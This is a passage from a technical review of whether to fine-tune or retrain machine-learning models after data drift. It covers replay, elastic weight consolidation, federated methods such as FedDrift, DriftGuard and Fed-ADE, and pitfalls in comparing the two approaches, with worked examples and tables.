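Here y is the correct class, s_c is the score of class c, and n_c is its number of training samples. A class with no samples has n_c = 0 and drops out of the sum, so training no longer pushes its score down directly. This raised accuracy to 82.2%, although five of the 20 sites still did better with the unchanged model. In a related test with training data from all periods, each part alone gained less than one point.

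Jeon and colleagues also added a constant for rare and absent species after training, which could improve accuracy further. But they chose its size using future data, so the gain should be smaller in a real deployment.

### Keeping the old conditions

Even if the new samples cover every class, the model can forget the old conditions. This is a problem when those conditions persist or return. A hospital that fine-tunes on images from a new scanner may still use the old one in another ward, and a camera classifier updated in summer will have to classify snowy images again.

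The simplest protection is to keep the old weights. If the hospital knows which scanner made an image, it can send each image to the matching model. Choosing a model is harder when nobody knows in advance which one suits the next period. Jeon and colleagues found that an earlier model can beat the latest one when a season returns, but they identified the best model using labels from the period it was meant to predict.

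When old and new data arrive together and nothing reliably separates them, one model has to handle both. Replay mixes stored old samples into training:

L = (1 − ρ)·L_new + ρ·L_old

L_new and L_old are the average losses on new and stored samples, and ρ is the weight of the stored samples. With ρ = 0.5, a batch of 16 would contain eight new and eight stored samples. Replay also protects classes absent from the new samples if the store contains them. It requires old inputs and their labels. Privacy rules may forbid keeping these, and no single party in a federation holds them.

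Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs no old samples during the update. It penalises changes to each weight according to how much the old task depends on it:

L(w) = L_new(w) + (λ/2)·Σ Fᵢ·(wᵢ − wᵢ,old)²

Fᵢ is the importance of weight i. To calculate it, the team runs the old model on old data, takes the gradient of the log-probability of a label with respect to that weight, and averages the squared gradient over the samples. If all the importances are equal, the formula becomes the ordinary penalty on distance from the old weights.

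Suppose the new samples alone would move each of two weights by 0.5, the loss on those samples is half the squared distance from that target, and λ = 1. Each weight then moves by 0.5/(1 + F), where F is its importance. A weight with F = 9 moves by 0.05, while one with F = 0.25 moves by 0.4.

The method stores the old weights and an importance value for each weight, which the team has to compute before it deletes the old data. This doesn't always take less space than keeping the data. For a ResNet with 11 million weights, at four bytes per number, the two sets take 88 megabytes, as much as about 28,600 uncompressed CIFAR images. The main advantage is that the team doesn't need to keep any old records.

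The weakness is that importance describes only the effect of small changes to the old weights on the old data. Given Ji and colleagues' results, a lower learning rate is worth trying first.

### How much replay is enough?

In *Forget Forgetting*, Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025) varied how many images of earlier classes they stored while training a network on CIFAR-100. The network learned the 100 classes in ten groups of ten, with 500 training images per class. The table compares continuing from the old weights with training from scratch at each step, using the same stored and new images.

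| Old images kept per class | Warm start with replay | Cold start |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (4%) | 48.6% | 46.2% |
| 100 (20%) | 66.1% | 64.7% |
| 200 (40%) | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 300 (60%) | 73.3% | 76.0% |
| 400 (80%) | 75.7% | 78.9% |

Most of the gain came from the first 100 to 200 images per class. With larger stores, the cold start did better. Cho and colleagues attribute this to plasticity loss, since the network also learned new classes less well as the store grew. The test is harsher than most drift because it adds new classes nine times.

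A much smaller store of old data can be enough to protect the features. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, measured forgetting both in the network's answers and with a linear probe on its frozen features. Small stores largely prevented forgetting in the features, but preventing it in the answers took far more data. The gap disappeared only when the network replayed nearly all the old data. This also held when the classes stayed the same and only the inputs changed. Pretrained networks lost almost nothing in their features, even with very little replay.

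This happens because many different boundaries can correctly classify a handful of stored samples per class, but most of these boundaries misclassify some of the rest of the old data.

Studies of other kinds of model often report that less old data is enough. *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* (2025) found that 5–10% replay prevented severe forgetting when adapting language models. *Frozen in Time* (2026) reports that mixing in even a small fraction of old simulation data largely restored a physics model's earlier performance.

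A small amount of replay can also fail. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), replay kept a reasoning model's extra loss to about 3 points or less under gentle further training, but in a harsher test it only reduced the loss from 72.9 to 39.6 points.

These percentages don't carry over directly to a small update. Some are the share of old data in the training mix, and others are the share of the old dataset that is stored. Storing 4% of a 30,000-sample dataset means keeping 1,200 samples, or 20 times as many as 60 new ones. *Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition* (2026) makes the same point about a store of 80 images used with five new samples at a time. Replay worked well there but came close to ordinary pooled training. A team should therefore set ρ separately from the size of the store, so that the old samples don't outweigh the new ones.

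Storing about 100 samples per class is a reasonable start. *Memory-efficient Continual Learning with Prototypical Exemplar Condensation* (2026) reports that methods that select which samples to store usually need up to that many to stay competitive.

Under concept drift, the team needs to remove or relabel old samples whose labels no longer apply before replay. Otherwise, replay trains the model on the old rule again, as pooled retraining did after Ji and colleagues swapped the labels.

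### When forgetting is harmless, and how to detect it

Forgetting is harmless if the old conditions will not return. If a factory has scrapped its old camera, accuracy on that camera's images no longer matters. If the labelling rule has changed for good, accuracy under the old labels should fall, and a model that still scores well on them has not learned the new rule. Protecting the old performance in these cases only makes the new conditions harder to learn.

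The absence of a class from a small sample is much weaker evidence that it has gone. The team should assume that the class will return unless there is another reason to think it has gone, such as a withdrawn product.

If forgetting would matter, the team should set aside some old samples before the update and run these tests on both the old and the updated model:

| Test | What a fall in accuracy means |
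|---|---|
| Accuracy for each class and each old condition | The model has forgotten something, for whatever reason |
| Accuracy on absent classes when choosing only among them | The model confuses absent classes with each other, which a constant cannot repair |
| Accuracy of a class-mean classifier or a new linear probe on the frozen features | The features themselves have deteriorated, so the update needs replay or smaller changes |

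If only the first test gets worse for absent classes, biased scores are the likely cause and a constant is worth trying.

Testing on old samples doesn't measure how well the model recognises classes missing from the new samples under the new conditions. The team can estimate this by fine-tuning without one of the sampled classes at a time and testing the updated model on the class left out. With 60 labels spread over ten classes, this takes ten short runs with about six test samples each. Six samples are enough to reveal a collapse like the one at the wildlife cameras, but not a loss of a few points.

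## What changes when the global model was trained by federated learning?

After a drift, a federation can reuse the weights of its global model in two ways. Each client can fine-tune its own copy on its own new samples, or all clients can run a few more federated rounds and keep sharing one model. More rounds work well when the drift is the same for every client. When the clients' data drifts in different directions or at different times, one shared model cannot suit them all, so some recent systems combine both methods.

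### Federated averaging and the two repairs

Most federations train with federated averaging. As Collins, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *FedAvg with Fine Tuning*, describe it, the server starts a round by sending the current weights to the clients. Each client i takes several gradient steps on its own samples and returns its new weights wᵢ. The server then averages them, counting each client in proportion to its number of samples nᵢ:

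w_new = Σ nᵢ·wᵢ / Σ nᵢ

Suppose a model has a single weight, currently 1. After drift, the best value is 2 for client A, which has 300 samples, and 6 for client B, which has 100. Each gradient step halves the distance to the client's own best value, and each client takes two steps. Client A moves from 1 to 1.5 and then 1.75, while client B moves to 3.5 and then 4.75. The server's sample-weighted average is (300 × 1.75 + 100 × 4.75)/400 = 2.5.

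If the clients keep their own results instead of sending them to the server, they are doing local fine-tuning, and A ends up with 1.75 and B with 4.75. If they share the average, both have 2.5, and further rounds bring it to 3, which is too high for A and much too low for B. If the best value had moved to the same place for both clients, sharing would have done no harm, and B would have benefited from A's 300 samples.

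Local fine-tuning also needs no communication once a client has the global model, whereas every federated round sends the whole model to each participating client and back.

### Fine-tuning on each client

*Federated Asymptotics* (Cheng, Chadha and Duchi, 2022) analyses local fine-tuning for linear regression with many clients. With enough clients, the noise in their labels averages out of the global model, so its error on a client is r², the squared distance between that client's rule and the average rule of all clients. If the client fine-tunes the model to a perfect fit on its own samples, the fine-tuned model's error follows the same formula as for a centrally trained model, with r² as the old model's error.

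The remedy for noisy labels is also the same, a penalty on the squared distance from the global weights. For uncorrelated inputs with a variance of 1, the best strength for a client with n samples, d weights and label noise σ² is

λ = σ²·d / (n·r²)

With this penalty, local fine-tuning always has a lower expected error than either the unchanged global model or training on the client's own samples alone. But clients differ in r², so they need different penalties. The table applies the formulas to clients with 200 samples, 1,000 weights and σ² = 0.25, where the average rule has a squared length of 3. The last column assumes that a client training alone uses the best penalty towards zero.

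| r² | Best λ | Global model, unchanged | Fine-tuned to a perfect fit | Fine-tuned with the best penalty | Trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.5 | 0.100 | 0.143 | 0.095 | 2.54 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 3.26 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 4.00 | 3.26 | 3.26 | 5.66 |

A client close to the average gains almost nothing from fine-tuning, and fine-tuning without a penalty raises its error by 43%. Fine-tuning helps a client far from the average much more, and the penalty makes little difference there.

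This analysis assumes that the global model matches the average of the clients' current rules, which is no longer true after a shared drift. Suppose every client's rule is now at a squared distance of 4 from the old global model. A change common to all clients contributes 3, and the client's own change, in an unrelated direction, contributes 1. Local fine-tuning from the old model leaves an error of 3.26. If the federation first runs enough rounds to learn the common change, the error falls to 1.00, and local fine-tuning then reduces it to 0.85. If the clients' individual changes accounted for the whole distance, the extra rounds would leave the error at 4.00, and only local fine-tuning would reduce it.

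Cheng and colleagues also tested their predictions on handwritten characters, small photographs, Shakespeare's plays and posts from the programming site Stack Overflow. They trained only the last layer of a pretrained network for 400 rounds, then fine-tuned locally for ten epochs. On all four datasets, fine-tuning beat both the unchanged global model and training on each client alone. A more elaborate method, which trains the global model to adapt well, did about as well as plain fine-tuning. These tests did not include drift, so they measure how well fine-tuning handles lasting differences between clients.

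### Why federated weights can be a good starting point

The average model may predict badly for a particular client and still contain useful features. Collins and colleagues study clients whose rules combine the same few features in different proportions. If the inputs have 1,000 dimensions but only ten features matter, a client that already has those features needs to estimate only ten weights instead of 1,000, which takes far fewer samples.

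Federated averaging provably finds the shared features if each client takes at least two steps per round, and provably fails if each takes only one. All clients start a round with the same last layer, so their first changes to the features average out to a single direction, the one the average client uses. By the second step, each client's last layer has moved towards that client's own rule, so the changes to the features differ between clients and their average covers every direction the clients need.

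Variety among clients is therefore useful, because it can preserve feature directions that a network might otherwise lose. Tahir and colleagues found that a network trained on a single rule can lose all but one. The proof assumes linear features and unlimited data on each client. In an experiment, Collins and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR-100 with five classes per client, then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Its early layers changed much less during fine-tuning than those of a network trained with one local step per round, which suggests that they already suited the new images.

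### What a client gains and loses

Fine-tuning a model on one client's data makes it worse on other clients' data. In *FedAvg for HAR*, Peretti, De Luna and colleagues (2026) measured this for classifiers that recognise eight activities, such as walking and climbing stairs, from body-worn motion sensors. Each of the 15 people was a client. Training took 200 rounds, with five local epochs in each, and a client's personal model was its copy of the model after those five epochs.

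The global model was 81% accurate on everyone's combined test data, so it also averaged about 81% across the personal test sets that make up those data. The personal models did better on their owners' data, but could have gained at most 19 points on average. On the combined data they were 55% to 70% accurate, 11 to 26 points below the global model.

That loss matters only if the device's owner starts doing something new. In a second experiment, Peretti and colleagues removed one activity from each client's data and then tested the models on that activity. The global model recognised it better than the personal model for all 15 people. The researchers suggest keeping the global model on the device to screen for unusual activities, which adds little overhead because the client has already downloaded it.

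Sharing still helped the personal models. Models trained on one person's data alone scored only 30% to 60% on everyone's data. The personal accuracies may be too high because each person's training and test data come from the same recordings, which lasted about ten minutes per activity, and a model could do worse on the same person a month later.

### When clients drift at different times

Suppose two banks share a fraud filter, and a certain kind of payment has a 5% chance of being fraudulent at either bank. Fraudsters then start using such payments at the first bank, where the chance rises to 90%, but don't reach the second bank until three months later. During those months, if both banks process equally many of these payments, the model that best fits their combined data gives a 47.5% probability of fraud, which is badly wrong for both. More rounds of federated training can't fix this,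 because the correct probability for the same payment differs between the banks.

The combined data can also hide the drift. Jothimurugesan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning under Distributed Concept Drift*, examined satellite images used to classify buildings and land use. The mix of classes changed slowly worldwide but quickly in Africa, where single-unit homes became more common and places of worship less common. After 2014, a model trained on all regions was 48% accurate in Africa and 66% accurate elsewhere.

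Their system, FedDrift, keeps several global models and lets groups of clients share one. At each time step, it works as follows:

1. Each client tests every existing model on its new labelled data and picks the one with the lowest loss.
2. If even that loss is more than δ above the client's lowest loss at the previous step, the client starts a new model of its own.
3. The server compares the models in pairs and merges those that work about equally well on each other's data.
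4. The clients train each model by federated averaging, using the data assigned to it.

To compare models i and j, the server uses the distance

D(i, j) = max(Lᵢⱼ − Lᵢᵢ, Lⱼᵢ − Lⱼⱼ, 0)

where Lᵢⱼ is the loss of model i on the data of model j. Suppose model 1 has a loss of 0.20 on its own data and 0.25 on model 2's data, while model 2 has 0.22 on its own and 0.28 on model 1's. The distance is the larger of 0.05 and 0.06. With δ = 0.1, the server merges the two by averaging their weights in proportion to their training data. It repeats the comparison at every time step, because two new models that face the same drift may look different until they have trained for longer.

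A client that drifts later can switch to a model that other clients have already trained. In the bank example, the second bank would switch to the first bank's model when the fraudsters arrived, instead of learning the new pattern from its own few cases.

### How well FedDrift works

In the satellite image experiment, each of five world regions was a client with up to 1,000 new images per time step, and the clients ran ten rounds per step. FedDrift averaged 64.8% accuracy, compared with 58.9% for the best competing method and 58.6% for a single model without drift handling. In 2014, FedDrift moved Africa to a model that Oceania had started, and in 2016 it gave Africa its own model.

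Jothimurugesan and colleagues classify this drift as label shift. Adjusting the class probabilities for each region might have achieved part of the gain, but their main comparison doesn't include that correction. It also doesn't include fine-tuning a single global model separately in each region, so it doesn't test whether sharing models within groups is better than this simpler method.

FedDrift's advantage was largest when the labelling rules conflicted. In one test, ten clients classified handwritten digits and at various times swapped the labels of different pairs of digits. FedDrift reached 93.8% accuracy, close to the 94.3% of a version given the true groups, while the best competitor reached 83.0%. When the boundary between two classes moved only slightly, FedDrift did no better than a single model trained on the latest data.

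FedDrift may fail to merge the models of two clients that have the same labelling rule but different mixes of classes. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Classifier Clustering and Feature Alignment for Federated Learning under Distributed Concept Drift* that a model's loss depends on which classes a client has as well as on its labelling rule, so these clients can look different. When their models stay separate, each trains on less data than it could. FedDrift also has to store several whole models and send them to the clients for testing.

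The experiments used uneven class mixes and swapped different pairs of labels for different clients after 100 rounds. They had either 20 clients, all taking part in each round, or 100 clients, with a fifth taking part in each round. The comparison includes Ditto, which trains a personal model for each client and penalizes its distance from the global model.

| Method | Clothing images, 20 clients | Clothing images, 100 clients | CIFAR-10, 20 clients | CIFAR-10, 100 clients |
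|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 67.8% | 68.2% | 61.0% | 58.2% |
| Ditto | 78.5% | 79.6% | 67.5% | 63.4% |
| FedDrift | 79.0% | 87.8% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Their own method | 89.5% | 89.4% | 77.0% | 73.2% |

FedDrift did much better than the shared model on the clothing data but worse on CIFAR-10, by almost 13 points with 20 clients. Ditto did better than the shared model in all four tests.

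The method in the last row shares the features among all clients but gives each client its own last layer, which the client trains before the features. Separate last layers fit the earlier finding that a change in labels mainly requires a new last layer. After training, the server compares the last layers one class at a time and averages those that seem to follow the same rule. Two clients whose labels differ only for cats and dogs can therefore still share the part of the last layer for ships. To compare clients fairly, the method trains a temporary last layer on five samples of every class, so it would have trouble with a client that has no examples of a class.

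### Retraining only the devices that need it

Retraining every client whenever a few have drifted wastes computation, even when the method adapts well. Han, Wu and Varghese (2026) address this with DriftGuard, which is unrelated to the toxicity classifier of the same name. It divides the network into a part that all clients share and a part that only similar clients share. If average accuracy over all clients falls below a threshold, they all retrain the part they have in common. If one group's accuracy falls, only that group retrains, and only its own part of the network.

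To form the groups, each device sends the server a summary of which sections of the network its recent images activate. The images stay on the device, but the device needs labels for these images in order to measure its accuracy.

The experiments come close to the case of few new samples. At each time step, each of 20 devices received 30 labelled images and set aside ten to check accuracy. Over 30 steps, two or three devices at a time began to drift to another style of image, such as from photographs to sketches. Each retraining took five rounds. The table gives average accuracy and total computation (in the same relative units throughout) for a convolutional network on the PACS images and a transformer on the DomainNet images.

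| What retrains | PACS: accuracy | PACS: cost | DomainNet: accuracy | DomainNet: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All devices, one model | 60% | 0.54 | 60% | 0.21 |
| Only inaccurate devices, one model | 60% | 0.48 | 58% | 0.25 |
| All devices, partly personal models | 60% | 0.47 | 60% | 0.16 |
| Only inaccurate devices, partly personal models | 60% | 0.37 | 58% | 0.20 |
| Groups with separate models | 60% | 0.43 | 52% | 0.41 |
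| DriftGuard | 60% | 0.16 | 60% | 0.07 |

DriftGuard saved computation without making the models more accurate. The reported saving of up to 83% is relative to groups with separate models, which did badly on DomainNet. The saving was 22% to 57% relative to the strongest alternative. On PACS, all devices retrained together once, compared with 13 times when every alarm involved the whole federation.

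The saving in retraining time was smaller, at most 20% when Han, Wu and Varghese ran DriftGuard on 20 Raspberry Pi computers. On handwritten digits with a small transformer, DriftGuard used more resources than retraining only the inaccurate devices (0.09 against 0.06) and was just one point more accurate.

### Choosing the learning rate without labels

Clients that drift by different amounts also need different learning rates, and many have no labels with which to choose one. *Fed-ADE*, by Park, Joe and colleagues (2026), sets the rate from how much the model's outputs have changed since the previous batch:

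η = η_min + (η_max − η_min)·S

S is the average of two measures, each between 0 and 1. One compares the average predicted class probabilities in the two batches, and the other compares the average features. Both are based on the cosine similarity between the old and new averages.

Suppose a client's average predictions change from 70% cats and 30% dogs to 40% cats and 60% dogs. The cosine of the angle between (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6) is 0.84, so the first measure is 0.16. If the second measure is 0.04, S is 0.10. With learning rate limits of 0.000005 and 0.0001, the client uses a rate of about 0.000015.

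In Fed-ADE, each client trains without labels. It estimates its current class mix with the method of Lipton and colleagues and uses the estimate to weight the loss for each class. The server averages most of the layers, and each client then adapts its remaining layers alone, so every round uses both repairs.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 clients over 100 time steps, with label shift or covariate shift following four patterns. They compared Fed-ADE with the same system at three fixed learning rates. Fed-ADE beat the best fixed rate in 19 of 20 tests, and by 1.3 points on average across all 20. The exception was a test on CIFAR-10, where Fed-ADE scored 72.2% and the lowest fixed rate scored 72.8%.

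Avoiding a very bad rate matters more than these small gains. On a text dataset, the highest fixed rate reduced accuracy to between 20% and 27%, while Fed-ADE stayed near 96%. But someone still has to choose sensible limits on the rate. For the text data, the lower limit equaled the best fixed rate, so Fed-ADE started from a good value.

Fed-ADE's main comparison does not include an unadapted model, so it does not show how much accuracy the updates restored. The starting model was also trained centrally, although the method does not depend on this. Fed-ADE uses no labels, so it is unsuitable for concept drift.

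### Forgetting across a whole federation

If all clients fine-tune only on new data, averaging their weights does not preserve what the old model learned. Ur Rehman, Bahsi and Kalakoti (2026) show this in *Incremental Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection in IoT Networks* for a classifier that detects attacks on connected medical devices. Five clients with similar data started each update from the last saved weights and ran 15 rounds of 100 local epochs. A new family of attacks appeared in each period, and the final test set included every family.

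| Training data for each update | Attack or harmless, final accuracy | Type of attack, final accuracy | Total training time for the first task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None after the first period | 63.8% | 37.1% | 95 s |
| New attacks only | 45.9% | 9.1% | 280 s |
| New attacks and 100 retained samples | 96.8% | 59.1% | 256 s |
| New attacks and 1,000 retained samples | 97.3% | 68.6% | 340 s |
| Fresh samples of all attacks so far | 98.6% | 71.4% | 689 s |

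Fine-tuning on new attacks alone gave worse final results than never updating. Keeping a small store of old samples prevented most of the damage on the first task and took well under half the training time of the most accurate method. The second task, telling the types of attack apart, required more old data. Ur Rehman and colleagues also started each update from an average of all earlier models, but final accuracy was still only 56% to 59% on the first task and 9% to 18% on the second.

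These updates were much longer than a brief fine-tuning run and used up to 10,000 training samples for each kind of attack. The new attacks also reached all clients at the same time, so the results provide little evidence about drift that differs between clients.

*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Task-Free Federated Continual Forecasting via Two-Tier Replay* (Hallak and Kem, 2026) studied a global model trained by federated learning across 12 air-quality stations in Beijing. The model forecast temperature, fine-particle pollution and wind speed, which is regression rather than classification. The stations trained it on one year of data and then used it for three more years. If the forecast error at any station stayed above its usual range for two forecasts in a row, all 12 stations trained for five more rounds.

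The stations without drift take part to keep the global model from moving too far towards one station's problem. If all twelve stations have equal numbers of samples and one station's weights move by 1.2 while the others stay the same, the average moves by 0.1. This protects the other eleven, but the drifted station gets only a twelfth of its correction per round. Hallak and Kem did not test updates with the drifted stations alone, so the net benefit of including the others is unknown.

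Each station also keeps two stores of samples for replay. One holds representative samples from the first year and never changes, while the other holds the 300 most recent samples. On average, 80% of the samples replayed during an update come from the first store. The score in the next table adds the forecast error during use to any increase in error on the first year's data, so lower is better.

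| Method | Average score | Temperature, 6 hours ahead | Wind speed, 6 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.188 | 0.241 | 0.150 |
| Fine-tuning on recent samples only | 0.189 | 0.214 | 0.177 |
| Replay from a single store | 0.176 | 0.197 | 0.158 |
| Replay from two stores | 0.156 | 0.183 | 0.132 |

Plain fine-tuning improved temperature forecasts but made wind speed forecasts worse, and on average it was no better than leaving the model unchanged. Two stores worked better than one, probably because new samples gradually replace the old ones in a single store. The score combines forecasting and forgetting, so a lower value could mean better forecasting, less forgetting, or both.

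### A few more rounds or a federated cold start?

None of these drift experiments compares a few rounds of federated training from the old global weights with federated training from random weights on the same samples, so they can't show how many rounds the old weights save, or whether starting from random weights would eventually be more accurate. Cheng et al. and Peretti et al. compare federated models with models trained separately on each client's data. Peretti et al. also trained one model on all clients' pooled data, but neither study restarted a federation after a drift.

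The closest thing to such a test is in FedDrift's experiments on satellite images, where one competing method started from random weights and reached 49.4% accuracy, while the other methods started from a network pretrained on everyday photographs. Jothimurugesan and colleagues blame the random start for the low accuracy. But the method also grouped clients differently from FedDrift, and the pretrained weights did not come from an earlier federated model.

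Fine-tuning the earlier global model could require much less communication than a cold start. A network with 11 million weights takes up 44 megabytes, so a round in which 20 clients each download and upload it transfers about 1.8 gigabytes. Hallak and Kem used 100 rounds for the original training and five for each update. With the same numbers of rounds, this larger network would transfer 176 gigabytes in a cold start and 8.8 gigabytes in an update. The cold start might need fewer than 100 rounds, however, so a fair test would record the accuracy of both models after every round.

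Even without such a test, a cold start is often impractical when new samples are few. The 20 devices in the DriftGuard experiments had 600 labelled images in total at each step, including those set aside for checking, and the images came from several styles. Adding the old data is not always possible either, because some clients may have deleted their old samples or left the federation, in which case the old weights are all that remains of those data.

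## How can a comparison of fine-tuning and retraining mislead?

A team usually has to run its own comparison to learn whether fine-tuning beats retraining on its data. If it trains both models for the same few epochs on the same new samples and compares their accuracy, it can get the wrong answer for several reasons, many of which favour fine-tuning.

### Too little training for the cold start

Comparing the two methods after an equal number of epochs can favor fine-tuning, because a cold start begins further from the target. In the earlier formula for a single weight, the expected squared error is a²δ² + (1 − a)²v, where a is the share of the starting gap that remains. Let v be 0.25, and let the squared gap δ² be 1 for the old weight and 4 for the cold start.

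| Share of each gap left | Error of fine-tuning | Error of cold start |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.31 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 6% | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 0% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If both runs stop halfway, the cold start's error is more than three times the fine-tuned model's. If each stops at its own best point, the errors are 0.20 and 0.24. The new samples determine this weight. For weights they don't determine, the old model's advantage lasts no matter how long training runs, and a good comparison should measure the part of the advantage that lasts.

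He, Girshick and Dollár (2018), in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, found both kinds of advantage in networks that locate objects in photographs. Some started from random weights and others from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 100. With 118,000 training images, the lead disappeared as training continued:

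| Training steps | Random weights | ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|
| 180,000 | 36.8 | 40.3 |
| 360,000 | 40.6 | 40.9 |
| 540,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |

Even with 10,000 images, the cold start caught up with the pretrained network, scoring 25.9 after 220,000 steps against 26.0 after 60,000. With 1,000 images, it scored only 3.5 against 9.9. But He and colleagues had tuned the settings for the pretrained network, and when they searched separately for settings that suited the cold start, its score rose to 5.4. Unsuitable settings therefore explain 1.9 points of the 6.4-point gap. The rest seems to be a real benefit of the old weights when data are scarce.

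Longer training also reduced the gap in image classification. Shahriar (2026), in *Do Newer Lightweight CNNs Perform Better Under Resource Constraints?*, trained one small network from random weights for up to 20 epochs and another for up to 100. With the longer schedule, the advantage of starting from ImageNet weights fell from 5.4 to 3.3 points on CIFAR-10 and from 14.9 to 10.1 on CIFAR-100. About a third of the apparent benefit had come from the short schedule, although each figure comes from a single run.

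Fine-tuning and retraining from random weights also need different settings. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) found that training from random weights generally worked best with higher learning rates and a stronger penalty on large weights. It also always benefited from longer training, while fine-tuning did not.

Even when fine-tuning and retraining are tuned separately, one can get a wider search than the other. For the plain malware network, Chen and colleagues list five learning rates and four training lengths for the cold start, or 20 combinations. The warm start also had two learning rates and two training lengths for the monthly updates, which makes 80 combinations. The wider search could explain some of the warm start's small average lead.

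The team can compare the two methods fairly by training each model until its loss on held-out new samples stops falling and trying the same number of settings for each. A fixed time limit makes sense if the team has to stop after an hour, but the result then measures how quickly each model learns. Training both models for the same number of epochs also doesn't show that fine-tuning saves time. In *Cross-Geometry Transferability Assessment of Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), a study of models that predict the forces between atoms, fine-tuning was more accurate than training from scratch, but both ran for 50 epochs and took about the same time.

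The team can measure the training saved by recording how much each model needs to reach the same loss. *Beyond IceBERT* (2026) does this for Icelandic language models. A warm start from an English model needed at most 40 tokens (pieces of text) per weight to reach the loss that a cold start reached with 80. When both used the same amount of text, the warm start's loss was lower by 0.29 to 0.88 at 10 tokens per weight, but by only 0.08 to 0.14 at 80.

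### A comparator that is too easy to beat

Different comparisons answer different questions:

| If fine-tuning beats | The team learns that |
|---|---|
| The unchanged old model | The update was worth making |
| The old model after recalibration or with a new threshold | Changing the weights was worth making |
| New-data-only retraining | The old weights or the data behind them are useful |
| Pooled retraining | Training on the new samples last works better than mixing them with the old |

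In the red-tint sequence of Ji and colleagues, fine-tuning beat retraining on only the new data by 12 points, but it beat retraining on the old and new data together by only 2. A team that still had its old data could therefore have got most of the 12-point gain without reusing any weights. The benchmark's main results leave out both the unchanged model and recalibration, so they can't show how much of the problem a simpler fix would have solved.

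The old model's accuracy before the drift is a poor comparator too, because the new data may simply be harder to classify. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, divide the old model's accuracy in a later period by the accuracy of a model trained on that period:

transfer ratio = accuracy of old model / accuracy of model trained on the later period

They also average both accuracies over several later periods before dividing. On the yearbook photographs, one model from around 1970 was about 99% accurate in its own period and 77% accurate later. The ratio was about 90%, which implies that models trained on the later periods reached about 86%. About 13 points of the 22-point fall therefore came from harder photographs, and an update could recover only the other 9.

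The ratio can help explain a fall in accuracy, but it is a bad way to choose a model. On satellite images, plain fine-tuning (27.1%) was slightly more accurate in later years than synaptic intelligence (26.8%), a method that protects important weights. But fine-tuning had a lower average ratio, 76% against 80%, apparently because each method is divided by its own reference and fine-tuning had the stronger reference. The reference is also poorly trained when there are few new samples, so the ratio will make the old model look better than it is.

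### A test set too small for the gain

If a model classifies 85 of 100 test samples correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is √(0.85 × 0.15/100), or 3.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 7 points either way. With 1,000 samples, it still extends 2.2 points either way.

Testing both models on the same samples helps, because the samples that both get right or both get wrong do not affect the difference. Suppose fine-tuning gets 88 of 100 right and retraining gets 85. They disagree on 13 samples, of which fine-tuning gets 8 right and retraining 5. McNemar's test calculates how often 13 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 8 to 5. This happens 58% of the time, so the 3-point lead is no evidence of a real difference. If the same proportions held in 1,000 samples, the split would be 80 to 50, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance only about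 1% of the time.

Shahriar used this test together with a paired bootstrap, which redraws the test set many times with replacement and recalculates the difference each time. Even with 10,000 test images, one pretrained network led another by 0.53 points on CIFAR-100 when the true difference could have been zero. A lead of 1.04 points on another dataset had an interval from 0.23 to 1.84.

Both methods treat the trained models as fixed, so they cannot show whether a different set of 60 new samples or a different random seed would have reversed the result. To find out, the team has to draw the new samples repeatedly and train every method on each draw. Suppose fine-tuning leads by 4, −1, 3, 6 and −2 points in five draws. The average lead is 2 points with a standard error of 1.5, and the 95% interval runs from about −2 to 6. If the draws share many samples, the true uncertainty is larger.

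With very few repetitions, a statistical test may be unable to detect even a large difference. Dasari had ten versions of the synthetic stream but only three of each real one. With three pairs, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a common paired test, cannot give a p-value below 0.25, however large the difference is. A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter, so it is useful to decide in advance how large a gain would need to be. Nine of the 54 differences between policies for continuously updated models were significant, but all were smaller than 1.5 points.

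Testing many methods also produces some low p-values by chance. Dasari corrected for this with the Holm–Bonferroni method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by that number minus one, and so on. With three comparisons, a smallest p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.09.

### Settings chosen on the wrong period

A random split puts samples from the same weeks in both the training and the validation set. Settings that fit the details of those weeks then look good, even if the details soon change. Chen and colleagues compared the F1 scores of two settings for each of two classifiers, first on random splits of the 2012 apps and then over the next six months with monthly updates:

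| Classifier and setting | Random splits of 2012 | January to June 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weaker penalty | 96.3% | 87.9% |
| Linear, stronger penalty | 95.8% | 90.0% |
| 100 decision trees | 99.7% | 88.6% |
| 60 decision trees | 99.5% | 89.5% |

The wrong setting scored better on the random splits both times. For the linear classifier, choosing it would have lowered performance by 2.1 points in the following months, more than the average difference between warm and cold starts in the same study.

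Validating on old data can also make fine-tuning look less useful than it is. The old model already fits those data, so almost any change to its weights looks harmful. The team would then pick the lowest learning rate and the shortest run, and conclude that fine-tuning achieves little.

Chen and colleagues avoid both problems by choosing the settings on the six months after the training year and testing only on later months. A team with 60 labels collected over six weeks can similarly train on the first four weeks and validate on the last two. If all the labels come from a single week, the team can validate on random groups, but the test samples should still come from a later week.

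The order also matters for preprocessing, because an average used to rescale a feature, or a list of the most useful features, can carry information from the test period into training. Dasari calculated the scaling on data from before the drift.

### Test samples that the old model has already seen

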